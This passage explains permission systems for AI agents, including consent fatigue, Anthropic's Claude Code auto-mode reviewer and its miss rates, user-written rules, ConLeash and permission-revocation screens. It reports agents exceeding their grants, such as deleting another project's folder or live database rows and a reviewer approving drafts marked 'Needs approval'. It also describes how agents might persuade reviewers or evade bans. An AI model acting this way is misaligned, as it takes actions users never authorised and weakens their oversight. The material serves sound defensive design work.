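Consent fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites it as a reason additional prompts may become less effective. Three of the interview participants in the 2012 Android study had once read permissions but had since stopped. A fourth had worried about apps that wanted her location, but stopped worrying after she saw so many apps request it.

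Usage records show what people click without relying on their memory. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic published this figure on 7 August to explain why it was replacing most of these prompts with an automated reviewer that blocks risky actions. Anthropic sells the product, so it had an interest in how the prompts and the reviewer compared.

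A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Let *b* be the share of prompts that are harmful, *g* the share of harmless prompts that a user approves, and *u* the share of harmful ones that the user approves. The overall approval rate is

(1 − *b*) × *g* + *b* × *u*

Anthropic acknowledges that most permission prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Suppose 1% are for harmful ones. A user who refuses all of the harmful prompts and approves 98% of the rest has an approval rate of 97%. So does a user who approves half of the harmful prompts and 97.5% of the rest. Readers cannot tell from the approval rate alone whether a user is careful or misses half of the harmful requests.

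The company also reports that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. This suggests that they pay more attention to plans. However, a developer may reject a safe plan because it is a poor way to write the program, so attention may account for only part of the difference.

Many users avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses them. This is risky, but reading every prompt carefully takes a lot of time. If one prompt in a thousand were harmful and each took 33 seconds to judge, as with the most effective version in Hossain's experiment, a person would spend more than nine hours reading for every harmful request, and might still approve it.

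### People and an automated reviewer on the same commands

To measure whether people would refuse a dangerous action, a researcher has to know which action is dangerous. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester answered.

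The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), and the automated reviewer blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). The numbers that Anthropic gives for their disagreements make it possible to fill in the rest:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the person and the reviewer had both checked every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943, six more than the reviewer alone. In this test, a person who answered every prompt would have added very little protection. A person who saw only a few doubtful cases might do better, but the experiment did not test this.

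The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed level. This fits consent fatigue, although the people who answered 50 prompts may also have differed from the others, for instance by clicking faster. If Ana's attention declined in the same way, the assistant would protect her better by asking about a non-refundable room before asking fifty routine questions.

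The test probably underestimates how careful people are with their own work, because the testers had no project of their own to lose and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. The comparison also omits how many harmless commands the reviewer blocked. A reviewer that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands, which is why Hossain and colleagues counted both kinds of decision.

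Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A language model graded the harm in each session and judged whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. Unlike the experiment, this analysis covered real projects, but users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

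On 22 October, Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Its published data covers only Claude Code. An automated reviewer needs to know little about the user to recognise a command that would wipe a disk, but it may have no evidence that Ana has decided to stay with a friend. Ana could spot an unwanted hotel booking without technical knowledge, if she read the prompt and it named the hotel. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

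## Ways for users to set limits without approving every action

A system that asks Ana for approval less often has to get its limits from somewhere else. It can use actions she would take anyway, rules she wrote earlier, or another program's judgement, or it can let her reverse mistakes.

### Permission through an ordinary action

When an application opens a trusted file dialog, the operating system displays the list of files. If the user picks one, the application receives only that file. Choosing the file grants the permission, so the user doesn't have to answer a separate question about it. *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) extended this idea to cameras, location, contacts and other resources that belong to the user.

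Their design gives each kind of resource its own buttons, called access control gadgets. An application can place a gadget in its window but can't change the gadget's appearance. The steps for a camera are as follows.

1. A photo application leaves a space in its window for the camera button.
2. The resource monitor, a trusted program in charge of the camera, draws the button there.
3. Ana presses it. The operating system confirms that the press came from a physical device, such as the touchscreen.
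4. The monitor lets that application take a picture. A gadget can also grant access for a session or permanently.

The button works only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, so an application can't place it under a finger that is already moving. An application can't gain permissions by forging the button, because only a press on the real one changes them.

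The design doesn't help a user who mistakes a malicious application for a genuine one, and it doesn't control what an application does with data it has properly received. If Ana picks her passport scan, the application can send it to someone else.

The method weakens further when an agent makes the choices. Suppose the assistant selects the passport scan at three in the morning, and Ana has done nothing to indicate permission. If the operating system accepts a simulated click from the assistant, the click reflects only the assistant's choice, which a stranger's email may have prompted. If the system rejects the click, the assistant has to wait for Ana, so the file dialog becomes another approval prompt.

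It still works wherever Ana makes a choice herself. On the first day, she could pick the passport scan and the airline in one dialog, which would give the assistant permission to send that file to that airline. If the assistant later shows her three hotels, tapping one could authorise it to book that hotel at the displayed price. Most of the assistant's work between these choices needs a different kind of limit.

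### Standing rules in plain language

A standing rule lets a user make a decision before the agent acts. An experiment in August 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such rules with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They all supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and the other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

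The participants worked in one of three conditions:

- 34 people allowed or denied every action.
- 44 people had an automated reviewer. A language model let 8 actions through and sent the other 10, including all 7 that overreached, to the participant.
- 35 people wrote four rules before the day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

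| Result | Every action | Automated reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions, including writing rules | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |

The agent completed 94.1% of the necessary actions when people decided on each one and 96.9% with the reviewer, and completion also stayed high with standing rules. After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than deciding on every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the reviewer, but this difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. It is uncertain whether the rules saved time compared with deciding on every action, since the interval ran from 46.3 seconds less to 20.6 seconds more.

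The rules protected people poorly because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left those decisions to them. These rules produced prompts for 199 overreaching actions, and participants approved 133 of them. "Allow" rules let another 15 through, and "never" rules blocked 31. Rule writers approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, while people who decided on every action approved 40.3%. The cause of this gap is unclear from the experiment because rule writers received prompts only in the categories they had set to "ask".

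Every request for private information in the simulation was overreach, so participants could have chosen "never" without losing anything. Only 10 of 35 chose it, but they couldn't know in advance that every request would be overreach. Ana would have a harder choice about money, since "never" would prevent the trip and "allow" would let the agent pay any price. She needs a rule that limits both the amount and the purpose. The paper suggests that an interface could show in advance how many prompts an "ask" rule is likely to cause, and could turn repeated approvals for one recipient into a narrower rule for the user to confirm.

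The participants had no real money or data at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes. The researcher later recruited more people for the standing-rules group only, but the result was similar without them.

A real system would also have to work out which tools a rule covers. In a separate test with simulated "never" rules, a language model that classified tools by their descriptions failed to stop 14% of the tools in a forbidden category and stopped 4% of those outside it. These errors did not affect the experiment with people, because the researcher had set the categories by hand.

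### Predicting the user's answer

A program can infer a user's rules from their earlier decisions, so the user doesn't have to write them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which data an imaginary assistant could share with various tools. Their predictor combines a language model, which uses the person's earlier decisions, some demographic details and stated attitudes to privacy, with a recommender, similar to those that suggest films, which finds people who have made similar decisions.

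The predictor was right 85.1% of the time. About 69% of the decisions in the test data were grants, so a program that always answered "share" would have been right that often. The predictor wrongly answered "share" for 15.2% of the refusals.

Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the system acted only on its confident predictions, but these covered only 25.9% of requests. Out of 100 requests, Ana would still have to answer about 74 herself, and the predictor would probably get one or two of the others wrong. The predictor was also less accurate without earlier decisions from the person, at 66.9%, compared with 77.7% when it had decisions from one to four tasks.

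For the data involved in Ana's trip, the predictor was right 95.5% of the time about travel destinations, 75.9% about itineraries and 59.1% about payment details. With payment details it mostly erred towards refusal, predicting "don't share" in 87.5% of the cases where people would have shared them. Participants disagreed most about such sensitive data and agreed about music and hobbies. The predictor therefore mainly saves users prompts about less sensitive data, where a mistake would matter less.

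Accuracy may be lower in real use. The reported figures cover only decisions to always or never share something, and leave out the cases people wanted to judge individually. Wu and colleagues also found that people became less willing to let an agent share data automatically after it had made a mistake. If the assistant booked the wrong dates in week two, Ana's answers from week one would be a poor guide to what she wanted in week three.

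### Narrower and wider versions of a permission

Suppose the assistant wants to email a registration form to Ana's hotel. A typical prompt lets her allow this once or always, and "always" covers every later email, with any attachment and any recipient. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, present ConLeash, a program between the agent and its tools that offers permissions of different widths. Ana's options might be:

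- this form, to this address
- any file in the trip folder, to this address
- any file in the trip folder, to any address

ConLeash describes each call by four properties: where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does, such as reading or deleting. Let *c* be a new call and *p* a permission Ana has already given. In simplified form, *p* covers *c* if

source(*c*) ⊑ source(*p*), destination(*c*) ⊑ destination(*p*), sensitivity(*c*) ⊆ sensitivity(*p*) and effects(*c*) ⊆ effects(*p*)

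where ⊑ means "is the same as or narrower than". If Ana has let the assistant read files in the trip folder, it can read another file there without a prompt. Deleting that file would need a new decision because the effect is wider, and so would reading her tax folder because the source is wider. A language model fills in the four properties, and ordinary code makes the comparison.

Users can also write absolute bans in everyday language, such as "never send files outside the trip folder to anyone else". ConLeash translates these into rules that no later permission can override. It tracks sensitive data as it moves between tools, so the assistant couldn't get around a ban by compressing a tax return before attaching it.

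In one study, 16 participants each did some tasks with ConLeash and others with ordinary prompts. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts, and 15 of the 16 preferred ConLeash. Earlier permissions let 41.9% of the tool calls go ahead without a prompt. ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 bans that participants wrote, but failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos".

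More lasting permissions are an improvement only if people choose the right scope, and a preference for the interface doesn't show that they did. The study was also small. Its participants came from departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn, and nine of them used agents every day. ConLeash can't yet express a time limit such as "allow for today", so it couldn't automatically end a permission when Ana's trip was over.

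In another test, Li and colleagues replayed 50 recorded work sessions from six developers. ConLeash caught 278 of 291 calls that went beyond what the user had previously allowed, while Claude Code's auto mode caught 6. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another, and auto mode allowed it as a local file operation. The researchers point out that the two systems check for different things, since auto mode judges whether an action is dangerous in itself and has no record of the limits of the user's earlier consent.

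### Automated review in Claude Code

The automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode is a second language model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect later through version control.
2. For any other action, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations or the results of its tools.
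3. A quick check answers "block" or "allow", and errs towards blocking. If it flags the action, the reviewer reasons about the same material more carefully.
4. If the reviewer still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system stops the agent and asks the person. If the agent is running without a screen, the program ends.

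Leaving out the agent's explanations prevents the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision. Leaving out tool results keeps planted instructions away from the reviewer, although the agent still reads them. A separate program scans those results and adds a warning if they look like an attack. Without the tool results, however, the reviewer can't trace where a detail came from. If the assistant cancelled booking 7731, the reviewer couldn't tell whether the assistant got the number from Ana's confirmation or made it up.

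A user's older rules can also undermine the review. Someone tired of prompts may have allowed every Python command, which would keep the riskiest commands from reaching the reviewer. Auto mode therefore suspends such broad rules and keeps narrow ones.

Helper agents need extra checks. When the main agent starts a helper, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so whatever it asks for looks authorised. The reviewer therefore checks each task before the main agent hands it over, and checks the helper's actions again when the helper returns its results. If the reviewer finds a problem at that point, it adds a warning but doesn't discard the results.

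Anthropic published these error rates:

| Test | Quick check alone | Full review |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic staff: wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded what the user wanted: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The careful second check makes the system far less annoying but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% estimate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they leave out overreach that nobody noticed.

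In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A reviewer for Ana's assistant could similarly treat "sort out the hotel" as consent to book a room she can't cancel. Human testers did much worse than the reviewer in Anthropic's later comparison, but that test used plainly dangerous commands, which can be judged with less regard to what the user meant. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommends isolated environments even with the reviewer on.

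### Delegating the decision to delegate

With automated review, Ana delegates the trip to one model and lets another decide what the first is permitted to do. Critics can fairly object that this gives her less control, because the reviewer interprets her words while she is away and its maker wrote most of its rules. If the same company built both models, they may also miss the same problems.

How serious this is depends on whether the reviewer can add authority. Let *G* be the set of actions that Ana's grant allows and *V* the set that the reviewer would pass. If the reviewer can only block, the assistant may perform

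*G* ∩ *V*

and a mistaken pass gives it nothing that Ana had not already granted. If the reviewer can also approve new authority in her place, the assistant may perform

*G* ∪ *V*

where ∪ means "in either set". A single mistake could then take the assistant past 900 euros.

The objection is much weaker when the reviewer has the blocking role. The reviewer is then an extra safeguard, and the main risk is that Ana relies on it and makes *G* wider than she otherwise would. When the reviewer has the approving role, the objection holds unless a firm limit, such as a sandbox or a spending cap, constrains both models. Auto mode has the approving role because it approves actions that would otherwise have needed the user's consent. It is still an improvement for someone who had already switched off all prompts.

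Users should at least know which role the reviewer has. Anthropic lets them turn auto mode on and off and read and edit its default rules. But Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found a hidden reviewer in the company's Claude chatbot. They had set the permission to create email drafts to "Needs approval", but Claude created a draft without asking. A logged request contained a note that no approval was required. They reproduced this behavior on at least three occasions in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. Users could prevent it only by blocking the tool, since the chatbot had no setting that required approval every time.

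### What proposals and products let users change

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and 5 commercial agents. Among the proposals, 12 reduced the work of specifying permissions, 11 had a formal basis for their rules, and 12 enforced decisions without relying on AI, but none fully combined all three.

Only six proposals, among them Progent and AC4A, clearly let users change or revoke a permission after the first decision. Two of the six, including MiniScope, allow changes only between sessions. With either of these, if Ana's assistant ran as one long session, she could not withdraw a permission until the session ended. Two other proposals learn rules from the user's answers but provide no way to undo those rules.

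Commercial agents generally did better at letting users change their settings, but each had gaps:

| Product | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | an AI reviewer sometimes approved actions under "Needs approval" without notice |
| Claude Cowork | an old session kept its access to a folder, and the app had no way to revoke it |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | the user had to approve every action that a permission covered, and could not do so in advance |
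| ChatGPT, agent mode | the remote browser had no permission settings, and the agent opened Gmail freely |
| Codex | the user could switch AI review on or off, but only for all tools in a session together |

In the Cowork case, Ana could easily think the old permissions have ended, because a new task starts without them. But if someone reopens the earlier task, its access returns. The only permanent remedies the researchers found were removing the app or using the operating system's own controls, where available.

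Most of these tests took place in late May and early June 2026, and the companies may have changed their products since then. Because the code is private, the researchers had to infer from the products' behaviour how they enforce permissions.

### Approving a plan

Ana can also review the assistant's plan before the assistant starts work. A plan is easier to judge than a series of commands because it shows how the steps fit together. But approval limits the assistant only if something enforces the plan. If the plan is just text in the model's context, an email the assistant reads the next day can lead it to do something else.

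To make the plan binding, the system has to turn it into permissions, as MiniScope does, and stop the assistant when a step falls outside them. Suppose the plan is to find a refundable room within two kilometres of the venue, book it for at most 130 euros a night and tell the hotel when Ana will arrive. Code can check the price, the cancellation terms, the distance and the recipient of the message.

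The assistant hasn't found a hotel yet, so it would be better for Ana to approve the plan in two parts. She first approves a search that involves no payments or outgoing mail. When the search is finished, she approves a particular hotel, with its price and terms. This requires two decisions from her, and she has the facts she needs when she makes the second.

A step in a plan can also sound more harmless than it is. For example, "Confirm the details with the hotel" might include sending her passport number. A useful plan therefore lists the data that will leave her accounts, and the assistant needs new approval to send anything else. Otherwise, it could treat her approval of the plan as consent to related actions that the plan didn't include, the mistake that causes most of auto mode's misses.

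### Records and undo

Some mistakes are cheap to correct afterwards. Claude Code's treatment of edits inside the project folder relies on this, since version control lets a developer compare the files and restore an earlier version. For Ana, the possibilities vary:

| Action | How she could undo it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant changes a calendar entry | restore the earlier version | as long as the service keeps it |
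| It writes an email | cancel it before it leaves | the end of any sending delay |
| It books a refundable room | cancel the booking | the hotel's deadline |
| It sends the hotel her passport number | ask the hotel to delete it | already too late to prevent disclosure |

The paper on standing rules suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. If the user does nothing, the action goes ahead, whereas an unanswered prompt would leave it undone. A 30-second countdown therefore amounts to automatic approval if the user is asleep.

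The delay should therefore match how often she checks the assistant. If she checks it every evening, her provider could hold its outgoing mail until she has seen the day's list. A thank-you note to the organisers can wait that long, but a cheap fare might be gone by noon. For urgent actions that she can't undo, she needs to set a limit beforehand.

Ana can undo a mistake only if she finds it, and she wouldn't read a raw log of 200 actions a day. A better record would group routine work into entries such as "read 140 messages about the trip", and list separately each payment, each new recipient and each change to something she made herself. The services that carried out the actions should supply the entries, because the assistant's own account may be wrong, as in Joshi's tests.

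### A screen for Ana

A list of connected applications typically shows the permissions that Ana agreed to on the consent screen. She also needs to know what the assistant can do with them and what would happen if she took them away. In the fourth week, with a flight booked and a hotel request pending, a more useful screen might look like this:

| Permission | What the assistant can bring about | Ends | Revoking it now would stop | Revoking it now would not stop |
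|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | read every message; pass messages to the flight and hotel agents; reset the passwords of her airline, hotel and old mail accounts | 20 November | new reading, within an hour | use of messages it has already copied, or of accounts it has already entered |
| Send mail | write to anyone from her address | 20 November | new messages, within an hour | messages already delivered |
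| Write to calendar | change or delete any appointment | 20 November | new changes, within an hour | changes already made |
| Spend up to 900 euros | spend the last 50 euros (430 spent, 420 on hold); use the card stored with her airline, outside the limit | 20 November | new payments under this grant, by the assistant and both its agents | the hotel booking: cannot tell |

The second column describes effective authority, which the provider could estimate from an account access graph. To do this, it has to know which accounts use Ana's address for password recovery. She could list them herself, though she would probably forget some, or the provider could search her mailbox for registration messages with her permission. The provider should label an incomplete column as incomplete, because Ana might otherwise take a short list as a sign of low risk.

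The date is the day renewals stop. The expiry time of an hourly access token would mislead her, because the token can be renewed. If every service checked for revocation each time a token was used, "within an hour" could become "immediately".

The provider needs a record of every grant derived from Ana's and of the work already under way to fill in the last two columns. If the flight agent also works for her colleague Ben, the screen should show that it will stop acting for her but continue for him. The hotel request is marked "cannot tell" because the hotel has no fence. Links beside the entry could let Ana message the hotel or start a cleanup grant for cancelling the room.

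Each row needs its own controls to narrow, pause or remove that permission. If Ana removes access to mail, the assistant can no longer request and use new reset links, which restricts it more than lowering its spending limit by 50 euros would. The assistant will also miss the hotel's confirmation, and the screen should show this before she decides.

She may still ignore the screen, as most people ignored Android's permission list. The provider could show it to her when it contains something new, such as when she opens an account the assistant could access.

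The screen and its buttons also need the protection that Roesner and colleagues designed for their gadgets. Without it, an assistant that controls Ana's browser could cover a row of the table or press "extend" itself.
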